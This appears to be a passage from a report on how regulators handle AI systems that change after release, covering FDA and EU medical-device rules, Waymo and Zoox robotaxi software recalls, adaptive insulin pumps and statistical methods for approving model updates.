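Devices that keep learning while in use are even rarer. When the FDA issued its 2024 guidance, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were "locked". The law had already allowed plans for automatic changes for two years, so it was not the only barrier. A maker that wants its device to retrain itself has to automate the collection of correct answers, the acceptance test and the decision to reject a bad update, and then convince the FDA that all three work without supervision.

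### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, private certification organisations called notified bodies assess most medical software before it is sold. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the maker of a certified device generally needs the notified body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety or performance.

As passed in 2024, the EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need such an assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after sale if the maker determined those changes in advance and described them in detail in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to meet the Act's requirements. These contents resemble the first two parts of an American plan.

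The exception applies to assessment under the AI Act and does not amend the Medical Device Regulation. A maker could therefore plan a change properly under the Act and still need its notified body's approval under the Regulation. Article 15 of the Act addresses a danger that the FDA's alarm example leaves open. It requires makers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

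The original Act applied these rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 August 2028 at the latest. Makers have not yet had to rely on the exception under either timetable, so nobody knows how strictly notified bodies will interpret it.

In 2023 the UK's medical regulator, the MHRA, agreed with the FDA and Health Canada on guiding principles for change plans. Under these principles, plans should focus on specific changes, rest on evidence, match the level of risk and be clear to users, and makers should consider the device's whole life. The principles make it easier for a company to prepare similar plans for the three countries, but they are not law and do not by themselves exempt a change from review.

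### Models that another company can change

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is based on the assumption that the device's maker controls the model, which is often untrue for generative AI. A company that sells software for drafting radiology reports may build it on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained and continues to update. If the supplier replaces that model, the radiology company's test results will apply to a version its customers no longer use, even though the radiology company changed nothing.

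The FDA raised the problem of how to authorise changes to medical AI in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. The agency stresses that the paper is not draft guidance and proposes no policy. The paper also does not consider whether the FDA would need new legal powers. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in the FDA paper. The law firm Covington expects that formal policy could be months or years away.

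According to Covington's summary of the paper, the FDA holds the device's maker responsible for evaluating the finished product, regardless of who built the foundation model. The agency asks what contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to a supplier's updates. The supplier could also voluntarily send the FDA a master file describing its model, and device makers could cite that file with permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

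The safest contract would guarantee access to one fixed version, and the device's maker could build the device to work only with that version. The maker could then test each of the supplier's updates before adopting it. This is only a temporary solution if the supplier eventually withdraws the old version, because the maker then has to move to a new one or stop selling the device.

Without such a contract, the maker can send the model the same test cases every day and look for changed answers. If an update affects 1% of cases, 300 randomly chosen test cases have a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. But many generative models vary their answers even when nobody has updated them, so the maker would need repeated runs to distinguish an update from ordinary variation. The check also detects an update only after it has happened, when some patients may already have received reports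 from the new version.

A master file could tell the FDA more about the supplier's model, but the model would still be hard to cover in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA expects the plan to list specific changes and explain how the device maker will retrain the model. A company that rents a model often doesn't know what the next version will contain or which data the supplier used. It could promise to adopt only versions that pass a fixed set of tests, but the FDA has not said whether it would accept such an open-ended promise.

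### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if the maker monitors the device closely afterwards. This matters for generative AI because nobody can test every question a doctor might ask or every answer the software might give. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the agency is considering a "competency-based approach" to testing, modelled loosely on how clinicians qualify to practise.

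If the FDA tested the competence of medical software as medical schools test students, it would still have to decide which updates require a new examination. A supplier can replace a model from one day to the next, whereas a doctor changes little in the month after an examination. Software can also make the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals at once. The comparison with clinicians still has some appeal, because medical schools do not test students on every possible patient and new doctors usually begin under supervision.

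The paper drew more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as offering competing advice. The strongest argument for relying more on monitoring is that tests before approval leave out how people actually use a product. In London, for example, the team found the mammography software's excess recalls only when it ran the software on the services' current images. If the FDA demanded near certainty before approval, it could also delay useful software without learning much about these local problems.

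The argument against relying on monitoring is that it finds a mistake only after the software has made it. Suppose a program drafts 2,000 radiology reports a week and misses a serious finding in one report in 1,000. If specialists recheck a random 2% of the reports, they will see 40 a week and find one such mistake about every 25 weeks. By then the program will have made about 50. The radiologists who sign the reports may catch many of these earlier, but only if they examine each image as carefully as they would without the draft.

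The trade is therefore much easier to defend when a clinician independently checks each output and can correct a mistake before it affects the patient than when software acts by itself, for example by changing a drug dose. The risk framework in the FDA's paper is consistent with this distinction. As Covington explains, the agency would rate a function by how directly it leads to action and how much harm a wrong output could cause, and could require more evidence for riskier functions. The paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would need, or how much of it a maker could collect after patients had started to depend on the device.

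## How faulty driving software is repaired across a fleet

A robotaxi company in the United States can change its driving software without asking the federal government first, whereas a maker of medical AI often needs an approved plan or a new submission. Federal law applies mainly afterwards, if the software has a safety defect.

### The repair sequence and US law

When a driving system handles a situation wrongly, the company usually works through these steps:

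1. It restricts the operational domain so that the cars avoid the situation, for example by keeping them off freeways.
2. It collects recordings of the failures and of similar situations that the cars handled correctly.
3. It changes the software offline. This may mean retraining a model, but also rewriting a planning rule, correcting a map or changing when a car asks for remote help.
4. It tests the new version in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads.
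5. It releases the new version to every vehicle, often in stages, and lifts the restriction.
6. It watches for recurrence.

The first step can be quick because it doesn't need a better model. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns robotaxis that slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not always stop. While Waymo was still working on a remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. Every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026, according to a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

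US makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no agency approves a model before sale. None of those standards tests whether a car recognises a closed ramp. Once a maker decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify the owners and fix the defect free of charge. The maker must also describe the remedy. NHTSA told Waymo in a letter to file an amended report because the first one contained no final remedy.

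NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect, order a recall and later examine whether the remedy worked. But federal recall law doesn't prescribe how many cases the company must collect or which simulations it must run, and NHTSA doesn't approve the new software before release. The company usually decides whether to restrict where and under what conditions its cars drive, unless a state intervenes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), for example, issues permits for testing and operating driverless cars and can limit those permits.

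Robotaxis can be recalled without any car going to a garage, and the recall can come after the repair, so its date is a poor guide to when the cars were dangerous. In one 2025 case, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told NHTSA that in its preliminary view neither of two software problems was a defect. It then filed a recall in March for software it had already replaced.

### Waymo and the closed freeways

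Waymo went through the repair sequence more than once in 2026 for much the same problem. The dates below, up to June, come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended on 2 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars respond to closures |
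| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area enter freeway lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software, and freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes in 11 more incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
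| 17 November | News outlets report that Waymo has paused freeway driving everywhere |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

The Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between the cones marking the closed lane. Waymo says its system wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

In the recall report it submitted on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and additional operating procedures but gave little detail. The amended version describes software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned roadworks and made more remote help available to cars that enter them.

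Waymo cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, based on the new recall documents. The last three probably involved the cars that entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, although *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates that event to 5 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

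Within days, the DMV banned Waymo from California freeways. A DMV spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events. In a second incident that counted against Waymo, one of its cars appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on a freeway. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the order applies to both driverless testing and commercial service. It stays in force until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work.

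California's order does not apply in other states, but Waymo stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had offered freeway rides. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

One of the two November recalls covers closed freeway lanes and appears to include Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, across its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The other concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the software update for this second recall on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

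Waymo had no final remedy for the problem with closed lanes when Rivers reported on 30 November. Its cars were staying off freeways, so Waymo was back at the first step of the sequence.

### Why the problem came back

Waymo has not said that a learned component was to blame, and it left the space for the cause blank on its June form, so the recurrence does not show that a retrained model failed. The map or a planning rule could be at fault instead. Prioritizing the wrong hazard sounds more like a planning error, but a planner can be learned or programmed. The repair combined new software with new procedures and remote help, so the recurrence is evidence against the repair as a whole but not against any single part.

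The June update may have fixed the spring's failures without covering the kinds of closure the cars met in October. A later release may have undone some of the repair, or the repair may have made each mile safer while the cars drove many more freeway miles. Waymo listed 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days up to 9 November. These totals don't allow a fair comparison of rates, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, mentioned "other events" that it did not list, and had a larger fleet by the autumn. Freeway mileage for each period would resolve much of the uncertainty.

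Events in the spring already lend some support to the first explanation. After Phoenix, Waymo improved the cars' response to freeway closures and lifted its restriction. A month later, cars in the Bay Area made a related mistake at a different kind of closure, where the entrance was a gap between cones instead of a ramp with a sign. Engineers can test a repair on every closure they have recorded and still miss one that looks different, and road crews set up new closures every night.

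Recurrence is hard to monitor, partly because failures come in clusters. All the cars run the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, others probably will too. The failures of the seven Bay Area cars on 18 May therefore give engineers much less information than seven unrelated failures would. Counting days with failures is safer, and the listed events fell on three days out of 38. At that rate, a fleet with no repair would still have about a one in three chance of going two weeks without a failure. Its chance of going 38 days without one would be 5%.

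Even that test may be too weak. The starting date of Waymo's later count may suggest that the cars entered no closed lanes between 25 June and the end of September. If so, the repair passed the test easily and still failed later. A summer without such entries supports the repair only for the closures that the cars met that summer, with the software they were running then.

Cars that learned on the road by changing their own weights would probably not have done better, because a car that drives past a closure sign gets no signal that it was wrong. A faster remedy would be to tell the other cars. If three cars are heading for the same closure, the company could block that stretch on the map as soon as it learns that the first has entered, and perhaps stop the other two. This restricts the operational domain immediately and involves no learning, but it works only if a person or a system notices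 the first mistake within minutes.

### School buses

The cause of Waymo's December 2025 school-bus recall is clearer. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says the company had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind a school bus with flashing red lights as being in the way, and the car drove on while children might still have been crossing.

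The feature for priority vehicles had existed before without causing this behaviour. A change to one function made another dangerous, much as retraining on closed ramps could make a car drive worse at roadworks. Waymo again does not say whether the new prediction method was learned.

Waymo's faulty software release reached most of its fleet in mid-September, and the first known event came on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. On 30 October the company decided to send out a correction outside its normal schedule, and it installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It decided on a recall on 2 December, after the installations were complete.

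School officials in Austin counted 19 Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes their complaint that five of these violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring them about software updates. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. The school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email sent on NHTSA's behalf, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had done so or planned to.

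The slow rollout cannot explain later incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating two from January 2026, along with other similar reports from Austin. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reported that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car.

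Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A car can also pass a bus without getting a citation, as the first known event showed.

### Smoke

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (July 2026) describes a much smaller problem, a single event on 20 June in which an empty robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. Nobody had put out cones yet. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. A remote worker then guided it back out.

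Zoox decided on a recall on 7 July, strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, and released an update to all 105 cars on 15 July. The whole sequence took 25 days. Zoox found no other event of this kind, which makes the repair hard to confirm. With 105 cars, the company may wait years for another one to encounter a smoke-covered fire with no cones around it, so most of the evidence will have to come from simulation and staged tests.

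Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US auto safety official had warned the industry a week earlier about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency workers. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA wants to finish broader competency standards for automated vehicles before President Trump's term ends.

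### Approval before release in Europe

In Europe, a carmaker needs type approval before it sells a new model. An authority checks the design against the rules, and its approval covers every car built to that design. The European Union's main law on type approval, Regulation 2018/858, also covers market surveillance, so carmakers face checks both before and after sale.

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, extends this control to software updates. The maker must have a certified system for managing updates and renew the certificate at least every three years. Before each update, it must record which vehicles will receive the software, check that the update is compatible with them and assess whether it affects any approved system. The maker needs the authority to extend the approval before release only if the update changes something on which the approval depends. If an installation fails,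 the vehicle must return to its previous software version or enter a safe state.

The manufacturer makes the first assessment of whether a software change needs the authority's attention. A retrained driving model presumably would, because approval of an automated driving function depends on how the car behaves, but a new colour scheme for the screen would not. Changes between these extremes are open to argument.

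This system might have caught the school-bus fault, but only if somebody had thought to test the new prediction method around buses. Authorities rely heavily on the maker's evidence, and Waymo's tests had evidently missed the problem. Advance control is more useful after a failure, because an authority can ask why the repair should work before the cars return to the road. California's DMV can now do this for Waymo's freeway driving, since it can keep the restriction until the company shows that its repair should work. In June, Waymo began resuming freeway driving a week before it filed its full description of the remedy with NHTSA.

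### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. The first text, UN Regulation 185, applies under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. A UN official expects it to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

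The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement. The second text, a Global Technical Regulation, gives such countries common requirements to put into their own law. Canada still has to write domestic rules (Vorano, 2026, *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles*). The UN vote does not by itself end self-certification in the United States.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the Global Technical Regulation, which requires makers to have a safety management system and a safety case, and to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also monitor the cars after release and report what they find. In countries that apply the rules, this makes the last step of the repair sequence a legal duty, instead of something a regulator investigates only when complaints accumulate.

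The rules are less settled on changes to approved systems. As with other UN approvals, a manufacturer has to notify the authority when it modifies an approved type. But GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds" among the subjects for later work, along with how in-service monitoring should work in practice. A company that retrains its model every month therefore can't yet be sure how large a change will need new approval. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

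### One update for every car

The main argument for fast updates is that a known fault keeps doing harm until it is corrected. Waymo's cars received 12 citations related to the school-bus fault in the 51 days from 25 September to 14 November 2025. At that rate, they might have received about seven more if an authority had needed an extra month to approve the correction. Ordinary recalls are also slow because many owners never bring their cars in, whereas Waymo reached every affected car within two weeks in both November 2025 and June 2026.

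Waymo could have avoided most of that risk during a longer review by keeping its cars away from school buses, such as by suspending service at school times, as Austin had asked. The case for skipping a review is therefore strongest when no practical restriction exists. But Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and if that is right, a restriction that sent its passengers back to human drivers for a month could cause more injuries than a rare fault would.

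The main argument against fast updates is that a bad one can reach every car before anyone notices. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but if a new release mishandles school buses, every car running it may make the same mistake on the same morning, in every city the company serves.

Companies reduce this danger by releasing software to a small part of the fleet first. This works well for common faults but poorly for rare ones. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the 12 citations work out to about one per 1.2 million miles. A trial on 1% of the fleet would cover about 20,000 miles a week and take around 14 months, on average, to produce one citation. A trial on 10% would take six weeks. The company can find such a fault much sooner if it reviews every encounter with a school bus instead of waiting for the police,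 but it has to know in advance that school buses are worth checking.

Another safeguard is returning to the previous version. Since the school-bus behaviour appeared only with the August release, this should have removed it, along with whatever the release had improved. But the engineers did not identify the behaviour until October. The previous version may also have worse faults, and after several updates it may no longer work with the current maps or sensors.

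Regulators can let some updates go out faster than others. An update that keeps cars off flooded roads or closed freeways can usually go out at once, since a mistaken restriction is likely to cause only a longer journey, provided that the cars don't stop in a live lane to obey it. Regulators should require evidence before an update puts cars back on those roads. Waymo's freeway cars returned to service twice in 2026 after the company judged its own corrections sufficient, and in California the third return now depends on the DMV.

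## Which ways of learning after deployment can be accepted

When a company retrains a driving model offline, engineers can test the new version and an authority can ask for evidence before any car depends on it. Software that learns in service uses each change as soon as it learns it. The table lists several schemes between these extremes, ordered by how much can change without a person's approval.

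| Scheme | What changes | Who checks each change | How to undo it | Authorised medical products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline retraining with a new release | Any or all of the weights | The maker, and sometimes a regulator, before release | Reinstall the previous release | Yes |
| Recalibration at one hospital | One or two numbers that correct the output | The maker or the hospital's analysts | Restore the old numbers | Possible if the authorisation covers local changes |
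| Adjusting a few bounded settings for one patient | A few numbers, within limits | Nobody, but the regulator reviews the whole learning system in advance | Reset the settings or switch to a preset programme | Yes, for insulin dosing |
| Adaptation to each batch of inputs | Averages inside the network, sometimes some weights | Nobody | Return to the stored values | No known example |
| Unrestricted learning in service | Potentially every weight | Nobody | Restore a saved copy, if there is one | No known example |

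Medical device makers rarely report even the first kind. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, reviewed FDA records up to July 2023 for 416 AI devices. Makers had submitted updates for 101 of them, most often to add a new task, such as finding fractures in ankles as well as wrists. They reported retraining on new data for only six devices. The true number is probably higher, because another 22 had changed in ways the records don't specify, and makers can release minor changes without a submission.

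Recalibration affects one hospital and is easy to reverse. Who may recalibrate a device depends on its authorisation. The rules are less settled for models that hospitals build themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

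Many vision networks subtract an average from each internal signal and divide the result by the signal's usual spread. They normally use averages stored during training. In batch adaptation, a less familiar method, the network recalculates these averages from the latest batch of images. This can cancel the effect of a new scanner that makes every image brighter, and it needs no labels.

The drawback is that one patient's result then depends on who else is in the batch. Suppose a signal for fluid in the lungs is 0 in healthy patients and 10 in sick ones. If one patient in ten is sick, the batch average is 1 and a sick patient stands out by 9. If an outbreak makes eight in ten sick, the average is 8 and the same patient stands out by only 2. Such a network isn't locked in the FDA's sense, even if its weights never change, because the same image can produce different outputs.

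Unrestricted learning can compensate for faults that no fixed model could. In the simulated magnetic network of Mizrahi and colleagues, the memory cells kept losing their weights at random while the network continued to learn. As long as the losses were rare enough, the network was as accurate as one with perfect memory. But this learning, too, relied on the simulation to supply the right answers.

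### Insulin pumps that learn

Some insulin systems already learn during use with the FDA's permission. The iLet, which the agency cleared in May 2023, needs only the user's body weight to start. Its software reads a glucose sensor and sets a dose every five minutes. One controller adapts to the user's background need for insulin, another handles corrections, and a third adapts the doses for meals, which the user announces as "usual", "more" or "less". The term for this in the summary published by the FDA is "lifelong adaptive learning".

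The Omnipod 5 learns more slowly. Its main learned setting is the adaptive basal rate, an estimate of the background insulin the user needs. Whenever the user fits a new Pod, usually every three days, the software recalculates this rate from a weighted average of past daily doses. The last four or five Pods, or 12 to 15 days, get the most weight, according to the German and Austrian guideline *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports*. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports that the pump can deliver up to four times the adaptive rate when glucose is high.

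The limits on the two systems have different weaknesses. The iLet's background dose cannot exceed 11.5 units an hour. Children in the main Omnipod trial used an average of 0.85 units of insulin per kilogram a day, so a child of 30 kg might need about 25 units, roughly half of it as background insulin. That is about 0.5 units an hour, so the iLet's maximum is more than 20 times what this child needs and offers little protection by itself. (The iLet also limits each automatic correction to 3 units while the sensor is working.)

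The Omnipod's limit is tighter, but it changes with the learned rate. Suppose the software weighted the last five Pods equally, and false readings made the pump deliver 50% too much insulin during one of them. The learned rate would rise by 10%, and the limit would rise with it.

The Omnipod and the iLet also differ in what they do when the sensor stops sending data. The Omnipod uses the adaptive rate or the preset rate, whichever is lower, according to *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes*. A learned rate that is too high therefore can't raise the dose above the one the user or doctor chose. The iLet, which has no preset rate, lets the user enter finger-prick readings and continues giving background insulin based on past needs, so a mistake in what it has learned can carry over into those doses.

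Clinical trials tested both systems while they were learning. The iLet trial randomly assigned 440 people at 16 sites to the iLet or their usual care for 13 weeks. The Omnipod trial had 240 participants and no control group. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* reports that children's glucose was in the target range 68.0% of the time over 13 weeks with the Omnipod, up from 52.5% before. For adolescents and adults, the figure rose from 64.7% to 73.9%. Three participants had severe low blood sugar, which the investigators did not attribute to the system, and one had ketoacidosis after a suspected failure at the site where insulin enters the body.

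By the end of such a trial, every participant's pump has different settings, so the trial tests the learning rule and its limits rather than one set of settings. This is a good answer to the worry that a system changed by learning is no longer the one its makers tested, at least when it learns only a few settings and the trial includes many kinds of users.

The trials compared a whole automated system with ordinary treatment, so they cannot show how much of the benefit came from adaptation. Thirteen weeks is also short for a system that may adapt for years. *Closed-loop therapy* describes a 12-month analysis of about 70,000 Omnipod users, in which the median time in range was 61% for those under 18 and 66% for adults. These figures are lower than in the trial, but this doesn't show that the learning deteriorated, because ordinary users differ from trial volunteers.

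FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires clinical data from the intended users, a record of commands and malfunctions, and safe operation when incoming data fall outside the specified bounds, but it has no separate requirements for learning. A maker whose device is allowed to adapt a user's rate still cannot freely change the rule that adapts it. Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, submitted its algorithm again in June 2025, and FDA (2025) cleared it that December.

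### Many small approvals

A pump's software can detect within hours whether a dose was too large. For most other models, someone has to approve each update using test data, and repeated approval creates problems that don't arise with a single approval.

Small permitted losses add up unless the maker compares each update with the original version, as in the FDA's alarm example. Luck adds up as well. A useless update has a 5% chance of passing a test at the usual 5% level. If a maker tests 20 useless updates independently, the chance that at least one passes is

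1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies rules for approving updates automatically. It borrows the term "bio-creep" from drug trials, where a series of new drugs, each only slightly worse than the last, can end with one much worse than the first.

In the simulations, an update was acceptable if it had better sensitivity or specificity than the reference version and was no more than 5 points worse on the other. The table gives the final version's average sensitivity over 50 runs of each simulation.

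| Approval policy | Updates gradually get worse | Updates improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Model retrains on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Not reported | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare with every approved version, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |

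In the first simulation, each update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Each update looked acceptable compared with the version before it, but under the policy that compared updates only with the latest version, both measures fell by about 7 points.

Comparing updates with the original model prevented most of that loss, but it did badly in the second simulation. Once the model had improved by about 10 points, an update could lose much of that gain and still beat the original, so the policy also approved updates that did so. A maker whose device has improved a lot since authorisation therefore needs to compare updates with a recent version too.

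The policy in the last row compares each update with every version approved so far. It also has an error budget, which allows an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again when the test leaves the 15-round window. In a variant, finding a version that is clearly better than the previous best also adds to the budget.

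This caution delays updates. When the model was retrained on growing data, its sensitivity averaged 82.5% over the whole period under the budgeted policy and 92.2% when every update was accepted. That comparison makes the reckless policy of accepting every update look better than it is, because nearly all the updates in this simulation were improvements.

A more serious problem appeared when shifting conditions kept changing which version was best. A version that had looked better on past data could be worse by the time the policy approved it. The budgeted policy ended with a sensitivity of about 63%, compared with 77% for a model that was never updated. The policy still controlled errors when conditions changed but the ranking of the versions stayed the same. Feng and colleagues therefore advise checking that the ranking is fairly stable before using the policy. They also suggest that experts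 could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### Later approval methods

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) describes an approval policy that learns to approve updates more or less readily according to how its earlier choices turned out. The deployed model can also abstain, for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0.2 for an abstention, the average penalty can't exceed 0.2 plus a small margin, provided that conditions change gradually.

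A model that always abstained would meet this guarantee, so the guarantee limits harm but does not ensure that the model is useful. It also assumes that someone can take over when the model abstains, and that correct answers for a sample of cases become available in every period. Feng excludes models that predict the effect of a treatment, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without it.

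Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, limit the chance of ever approving a bad update, however many the developers propose. They divide a fixed error budget so that update number r receives

total budget × 6 / (π² × r²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the shares never add up to more than the total. With a total of 5%, the first update gets a 3% chance of passing wrongly and the tenth gets 0.03%. The 64% in the earlier example falls to less than 5%. But stricter tests need more evidence. The tenth test would need about three times as many cases as an ordinary test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting the same improvement.

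Sun and colleagues tried the method on AI programs that analyse data, such as one that decides whether two drug products are equivalent. A language model proposed ten updates in each run. Without validation, the rate of false positive decisions reached 9.8% in the drug example and 18.3% in another, although the target was 5%. With the method, the rate stayed at or below 4.5%.

These programs are easier to test than medical devices because the researchers could simulate new data with known answers for every update. New data matters because developers who reuse a test set gradually fit their updates to it. In the extreme case, a program could answer every stored test case correctly and be wrong about everything else. A hospital cannot simulate patients nearly as faithfully, so it has to wait for new ones. The guarantee covers only the conditions that the tests represent.

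### Forgetting

When a network trains only on new data, it often gets worse at what it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An approval test can miss a loss of accuracy on patients it doesn't include.

Wu and colleagues measured how retraining at a new hospital affects models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They trained a model at each of three US hospitals, retrained it on 5,000 images from another hospital, and tested it at both. After retraining, the AUC rose by 0.075 on average at the new hospital but fell by 0.176 at the original one.

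Retraining a model from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) on images from a Boston hospital produced the largest gain. Its AUC rose from 0.645 to 0.883 in Boston but fell from 0.835 to 0.691 at the NIH. The worst trade-off came from retraining a Stanford model on NIH images, which raised its AUC at the NIH by only 0.012 and lowered it at Stanford by 0.221.

Wu and colleagues present the results as a challenge to approving one model for all hospitals, and the results don't rule out retraining for each site. If the NIH keeps its old version and Boston uses the new one, neither hospital loses anything. But a hospital that merges with another, or starts to receive different patients, may need the abilities its local version has lost. The team retrained only on images from the new site, using standard settings. Mixing in old images would probably have reduced the forgetting.

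An experiment with more gradual changes supports that guess. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, all FDA scientists, retrained a chest X-ray model four times as its patient population changed. Each new dataset kept some of the previous one. The model learned the new population and performed about as well as before on the old data.

They also propose three measurements that help to explain a change in a model's score after an update:

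- **Potential** is how much the old version's score falls when it moves from the old test data to the new.
- **Learning** is how much better the new version scores than the old one on the new data.
- **Retention** is the new version's average score on earlier test data, with recent data counting more.

Suppose the old version scored 0.80 on last year's patients but scores only 0.70 on this year's, while the new version scores 0.78 on this year's. The potential is 0.10 and the learning is 0.08. The update recovered most of the drop in performance, but it looks like a mistake because the published score fell from 0.80 to 0.78. Published scores can also make an update look better than it is. When the FDA team changed the population more quickly, the model got its highest score because the test set was easier.

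### Limits, trial runs and rollback

Manufacturers can make learning after deployment safer by limiting what may change, but this also restricts what the model can learn. In another of the FDA team's experiments, only the last layer of the X-ray model could change. The model stayed accurate on earlier patients, but its accuracy on current patients gradually declined because changing one layer wasn't enough to adapt to them. Limits are most useful when engineers know which few numbers are likely to need changing, as they do for insulin doses.

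If a learning system gets worse, its maker can return it to a frozen reference version. The maker can also compare the two continuously and raise an alarm when they disagree by more than a set amount. After a few years, drift may make the reference too poor for this, so the maker still needs to update it occasionally through an ordinary release.

A new version can run in the background without controlling the device, which is often called shadow mode. This works well for software that reads scans, because a specialist makes a diagnosis whichever version is running, and the new version's output can be checked against it. It works much less well for an insulin pump, because the user's glucose responds to the old version's dose and nobody can observe what the new version's dose would have done.

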